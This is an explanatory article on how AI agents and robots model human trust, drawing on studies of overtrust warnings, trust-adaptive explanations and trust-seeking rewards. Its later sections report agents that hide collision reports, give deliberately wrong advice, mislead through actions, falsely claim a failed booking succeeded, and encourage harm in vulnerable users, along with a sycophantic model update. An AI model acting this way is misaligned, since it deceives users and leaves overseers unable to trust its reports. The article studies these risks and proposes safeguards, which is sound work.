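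Agents seem better at judging which tasks they can usually complete than at judging whether a particular attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) studied small language-model agents in a simulated household. Before any training in self-assessment, the 7-billion-parameter agent's early confidence was fairly good at separating tasks it usually completed from tasks it usually failed (discrimination of about 0.83), but much worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task (0.61). Over whole attempts, the number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome better than the agent's confidence did.

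That pattern helps more with delegating tasks than with supervising them. In the earlier example, the operator gained most from knowing which half of the tasks was easier, and an agent like this might be able to tell them. It would be much less useful for warning them that a particular attempt was going wrong.

Agents could also show users the evidence behind an estimate. In an example from *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), a robot predicts that it will get a can into a basket in three out of five attempts, and that it may drop the can. The user also sees that the robot succeeded in seven out of ten attempts at a similar task, and can check the prediction against that record.

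### Prompting the operator

An agent that detects overtrust still has to respond to it. Okamura and Yamada's method detects overtrust from what the operator chooses to delegate. Overtrust usually means overestimating an agent's reliability, but their definition also takes the person's own ability into account. A person overtrusts the agent if they believe it is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse.

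With this definition, the agent doesn't need a number for trust. An operator who delegates a task presumably thinks the agent will do it better than they would, so if the agent is actually worse, the operator overtrusts it. Suppose an operator thinks the robot succeeds 80% of the time when it really succeeds 70% of the time, but knows that they succeed 85% of the time themselves. The overestimate is harmless because they would still do the task themselves, so it would trigger no warning.

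In their experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected checkpoints for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable until a thunderstorm began and 50% reliable after that. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. After the storm began, participants in some groups also received a cue if they chose automatic inspection and had used it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

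The constant indicator had little effect. Without cues, participants inspected 15% of the pictures themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. The most effective cue was a written message, "This choice might not be a good idea." In that group, manual inspection rose from 17% to 63%.

Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written message and 60% without cues. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but these figures are close to what the change in delegation should produce. Participants were right about 88% of the time when they inspected pictures themselves, so the team formula gives

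0.63 × 0.88 + 0.37 × 0.50 = 74%

with the message and 58% without. Participants also became significantly better at distinguishing damaged from undamaged road, by a standard measure of sensitivity.

Okamura and Yamada's results call for caution because the analysis included only 116 of their 194 participants. The others strayed from the route and ran out of time. The system could also identify when the drone had become worse than the participant because the researchers controlled the weather and the drone's reliability. In practice, an agent would have to estimate its own ability, which is difficult for current agents, as well as the operator's.

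It is also unclear whether the message calibrated participants' trust or whether they simply followed its instructions. A better test would be to clear the weather again and see whether they went back to automatic inspection.

### Adjusting explanations to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct both too little trust and too much. Their participants answered science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients. After each of 30 problems, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant added reasons supporting its next answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

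Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant, but in one, people answered science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had 30 participants. The first two rows of the table cover problems where the participant had initially disagreed with the AI.

| Result | Same advice at every trust level | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
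| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

The simulated assistant produced similar improvements, for doctors as well as laypeople. Giving explanations every time generally worked less well than giving them only when trust was low or high, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who often saw misleading explanations learned to distrust all explanations.

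A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. For people with low trust, the researchers tried a message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning, and this had little effect. The pause is easier to defend because it gives people time without telling them anything false. Srinivasan and Thomason also recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

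These results depend on asking for a trust rating after every problem. The researchers also tried five ways to estimate trust from the interaction instead, and the estimates' correlations with reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either low or high trust. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the alarms are false and half the real cases are missed.

Four of the five methods estimated trust using only how often the AI or the user was right and how confident the AI was. Estimates may improve if they also include whether the user accepted the AI's advice, since people accepted it much more often when their trust was high.

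This method responds to high trust whether or not the assistant deserves it, so it would not truly calibrate trust even if it estimated trust perfectly. An assistant that was right 98% of the time would still argue against its own answers whenever a user rated their trust at 9. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the assistant's actual trustworthiness instead. The accuracy of their simulated assistant was known, but an assistant working on unfamiliar problems would have to estimate its own.

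## Can an agent that models trust learn to exploit it?

An agent whose reward depends on appearing trustworthy can earn that reward by doing the job the way the operator likes, or by giving the operator less to object to, for example by hiding faults. Overtrust can develop without such tactics when an operator stops watching, but an agent with the wrong objective can actively produce false trust. In some conditions, such an agent can also gain by making people distrust it.

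### Why the 2014 robot hid nothing

Floyd and colleagues tested a robot that could change only its speed and padding, so it could not conceal a collision. Its objective did not discourage concealment, however, because any uninterrupted run raised its score.

Suppose designers added a third setting that controls whether the robot reports its collisions. Suppose also that a behaviour causes a collision in 60% of runs, and that the operator stops the robot after 95% of the collisions they know about. If the robot reports every collision, the operator interrupts 57% of runs, and the random-walk formula gives the robot a 20% chance of accepting the behaviour. If the robot reports nothing and the operator notices only a third of the collisions, they interrupt 19% of runs, and the chance rises to 99.9%, even though the robot collides just as often.

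The robot could find this setting without reasoning about the operator. The operator would take longer to reject silent behaviours, so the search would continue from them. The robot would then store them in its case memory and reuse them with later operators as proven solutions.

### When an agent gains from distrust

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot enters each site first and then advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear takes time, but going without it costs health if there is a threat. With the researchers' weights, the costs are:

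| | Gear on | Gear off |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The right choice therefore saves 49 points if there is a threat and 44 if there isn't. Trust follows Guo and Yang's Beta model, with a weight of 10 for correct advice and 20 for wrong advice.

The researchers compared two models of how trust affects compliance. In both, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust, t. In the disuse model, a person who doesn't follow the advice decides for themselves, using an intelligence report from before the mission. In the reverse-psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

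With a reverse-psychology person, honest advice gets the robot the choice it wants with probability t, and the opposite advice does so with probability 1 − t. The robot can give whichever advice is more likely to work, so a trust of 0.1 is as useful to it as a trust of 0.9. Trust is least useful at 0.5, where the robot's advice doesn't change the odds.

When trust is near that level, the robot gains by moving it in either direction, and it can lower trust faster than it can raise it. Suppose both counts in the Beta model are 50. Correct advice would raise trust to 60/110, or 0.55, while wrong advice would lower it to 50/120, or 0.42. At the next site, the robot could get its preferred choice 55% of the time after correct advice and 58% after wrong advice. The optimal robot therefore gives advice it expects to be wrong. It does so even when trust is slightly above 0.5, because the later gain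 outweighs the small immediate loss.

The disuse model removes this incentive, because ignoring bad advice doesn't turn it into a good decision. The robot then prefers high trust, as long as it treats its own scan as more accurate than the intelligence report. When Guo and colleagues had the robot treat the report as accurate instead, it preferred low trust. This is sensible, because a person with better information should rely less on the robot.

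Measuring trust calibration would not reveal that the robot is using reverse psychology. The robot gives a distrustful person mostly wrong advice, and the person mostly distrusts it, so their trust roughly matches the quality of the advice.

This may rarely happen in practice, since few people are likely to regularly do the opposite of what a threat detector recommends. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between humans, but they tested their model only in simulation.

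### Does a reward for trust solve the problem?

To discourage the manipulation, the researchers added a trust-seeking bonus. At site k, the robot earns an extra

80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

points if its advice matches whether a threat was present. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and less than 1 at the tenth. With it, the robot gives honest advice at most levels of trust while several sites remain. At the last site it still misleads people who distrust it.

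The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions for each condition, with a starting trust of 0.33 and an accurate robot scan. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot's assumption | Person's actual behaviour | Score without bonus | Final trust without bonus | Score with bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
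| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |

The bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 for robots that assumed reverse psychology. But robots that assumed disuse finished at 0.48 without any bonus, so the assumption about people mattered more than the bonus. When people's trust started at 0.67, the bonus had almost no downside.

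Wrongly assuming reverse psychology loses 98 points (809 − 711), and wrongly assuming disuse loses 110 (878 − 768). If q is the chance that the person really does the opposite, manipulating them by assuming reverse psychology gives a better expected score only if 110q > 98(1 − q), so q must be above 47%. Designers who think such people are rare could leave the reverse-psychology model out.

The bonus rewards only correct advice, which is the one thing that raises trust in the simulation. A robot that estimated trust from interruptions could earn a similar bonus by preventing interruptions, including by hiding its faults. The bonus would then have removed the incentive to create false distrust but added one to create false trust.

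Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, developed a reward that limits how many task points the robot can lose by seeking trust. They give each state of trust a value Φ and pay the robot

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

after each site, where γ is a discount that makes later points count for less. Over N sites these payments cancel, leaving only γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state). This closes one loophole. If a robot earned points whenever trust rose and lost none when it fell, it could profit by repeatedly damaging trust and repairing it.

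The paper doesn't write it this way, but with the Φ the researchers chose, the total simplifies to

ε × (share of advice that was correct) − a constant set by the starting state,

where ε is the maximum loss of task points the designers accept. In effect, the designers are putting a price on honesty. With ε = 30 and 15 sites, each correct piece of advice earns 2 points, while the choice of gear at the first site is worth 44 or 49. The robot will still mislead people when it expects to gain more than the price. In the simulation, it gave honest advice at more levels of trust with ε = 30 than with no bonus, and in most cases with ε = 300.

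With a large ε, the robot's expected total was higher when it started with low trust. Guo and colleagues suggest that low trust may leave more trust reward to earn. But the pattern comes largely from the constant, which the robot's actions cannot change, so it should give the robot little incentive to lower trust first.

### Misleading people through actions

An agent can exploit trust without giving advice, because people also draw conclusions from its actions. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) define a "trusting" person as someone who assumes that the robot isn't choosing its actions to influence them. This differs from trust in Lee and See's sense, because someone could make that assumption and still doubt that the robot will help them.

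In one example, a person and a robot set a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry at once. Both want more plates on the table, and each would rather the other did the work. The person doesn't know how much effort carrying costs the robot.

A straightforward robot carries two plates in each turn. A robot that plans around a trusting person carries one plate and then stops. The person concludes that carrying must be hard for the robot, and brings two more plates. Each party's reward is the number of plates on the table, minus a penalty for its effort in each turn. The robot's penalty is 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries that turn, and the person's is 0.25 times the square of theirs.

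| | Plates on the table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward robot | 4 | 4 − 0.2 × (2² + 2²) = 2.4 | 4 |
| Misleading robot | 3 | 3 − 0.2 × 1² = 2.8 | 3 − 0.25 × 2² = 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short. The robot misleads the person because it maximises its own reward using a model of how people learn, not because anyone programmed it to deceive.

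Such actions can also help the person. In another simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way to signal that it placed a high cost on effort. Both ended up with lower costs than when the robot pushed steadily towards the goal. The simulated person greatly underestimated the robot's effort cost at first, so even an exaggerated signal moved that estimate in the right direction.

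Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea with ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart. The volunteers shared control with a virtual robot that was rewarded partly for getting them involved. The robot always helped to balance the pendulum in five trials, but in the other five it pushed the pendulum off balance at the start.

People spent significantly more of the time steering when the robot did this (t(9) = 4.8, p < 0.001). But the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less time (t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05), so the robot got people more involved by making performance on their shared task worse.

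Participants rated their understanding of the two robots similarly, at 5.45 out of 7 for the helpful one and 5.05 for the other. Their agreement that the robot shared their goal was lower for the second robot, at 3.45 compared with 5.60. Losey and Sadigh take this as evidence that the second robot misled people, since its objective did include keeping the pendulum upright. Yet participants who thought its objective differed from theirs were partly right, because it also included getting them to do more of the work.

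The researchers have in mind uses such as rehabilitation, where a device that helps too much keeps the patient from exercising. A patient might agree to this in advance, but it would be much harder to justify in a rescue, where the team needs the task done.

### Do people stop being misled?

Losey and Sadigh used only simulations to test what happens when people don't respond as the robot expects. When the simulated people didn't learn from the robot's actions, the robot could do worse with misleading moves than with a straightforward strategy. The researchers recommend that a robot unsure how much people trust it start by assuming that they learn quickly, which leads it to make fewer misleading moves.

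*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) studied repeated interactions with real people. Participants drove a simulated car near an autonomous one that tried to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them. They earned points for making progress, so their goal conflicted with the autonomous car's. Over 36 trials, the 45 online participants became significantly more likely to pass the autonomous car instead of yielding. Ten people who drove with a steering wheel and pedals also made significantly more progress by the end.

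Experience therefore gives people some protection, but designers can build robots that overcome it. The same researchers proposed making the robot less predictable, including by keeping people unsure whether it would try to avoid a collision. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) went further by having the robot plan for how people adapt to it. In studies with 11 and 20 people, the robot maintained its influence across more than 25 interactions better than earlier methods did. The researchers argue that robots need some influence to coordinate with people, as when a car merges into traffic. Still, operators can't rely on experience to protect them from an agent that plans for what they will learn.

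### Language models trained on approval

Training on approval can teach a language model to manipulate people even if it isn't given an explicit model of trust. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This hid the failure from the user, as turning off the robot's collision reports would, but the model learned to do it without a designer adding such a setting.

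In another task, users described personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage the behaviour, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) barely detected the change. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does in real products.

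OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT made it noticeably more sycophantic with real users, to the point of fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with several other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

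Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update largely because users in a small trial liked it. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the launch, and has since promised to block launches over such problems even when user tests look good.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the episode, argues that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. The same argument applied to the two city operators on a much smaller scale. Adapting to each user would address this problem, but the experiment with the vulnerable 2% shows that an agent can personalise manipulation too.

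### Which safeguards would help?

One proposal is to reward the agent for task outcomes instead of trust. This reduces its incentive to hide faults, provided that someone else measures the outcomes. But the agent can still gain by manipulating the operator. The robot that gave false advice about protective gear was maximising task points, as was Chen and colleagues' simulated robot when it dropped bottles on purpose.

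Designers could also tell operators how the agent models their trust. In the plates example, the trick fails if the person realises that the robot may be misleading them and is already fairly confident that carrying plates takes it little effort. The robot then carries all four plates. But if the person has little idea how much effort carrying takes the robot, it can still get them to carry two, however rational they are. Operators therefore need facts about the robot's abilities as well as a description of its trust model.

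Designers can also test a strategy by asking whether it would still work if they disclosed it to the operator. Clearing the bottles before the wine glass would still work, and so would asking for help with difficult objects, but giving wrong advice in the hope that the operator will do the opposite would not.

A third safeguard is to let the agent change how it works, but not what the operator can find out about its work. It could usually adjust its speed and padding safely, but it should not be free to change its collision reports or to save risky manoeuvres for when the operator is busy. Explanations need care too, because a robot that chose the ones that led to the fewest interruptions might learn to give flattering ones. This safeguard is hard to apply to a language model, because almost everything it writes affects what the user knows.

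Independent audits would catch the silent robot quickly. It collides in 60% of runs, so an inspector who checks five random runs has a 99% chance of seeing at least one collision. Manipulation that targets vulnerable users is harder to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 has only a 64% chance of including one, and an auditor would need to sample about 150 for a 95% chance.

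Auditors should check what happened as well as what the agent said. For example, looking up a booking would expose a false claim that it had succeeded. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This stopped the trained model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking. Keeping some audit checks out of training would therefore be safer, because the agent could not learn to pass them.

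### Would it be safer to ignore trust?

Building agents that don't model trust wouldn't prevent manipulation, and it can make teams perform worse. The language models that learned to mislead users had been trained only on users' ratings. In the table-clearing and shelf experiments, the robots that ignored trust had more interruptions and their teams scored fewer points.

An agent that ignores what people think can also mislead them by accident. Suppose a robot returns with one plate because the other was dirty. The person may conclude, as in Losey and Sadigh's example, that the robot can carry only one. To correct that impression, the robot has to recognise that its action could have created it.
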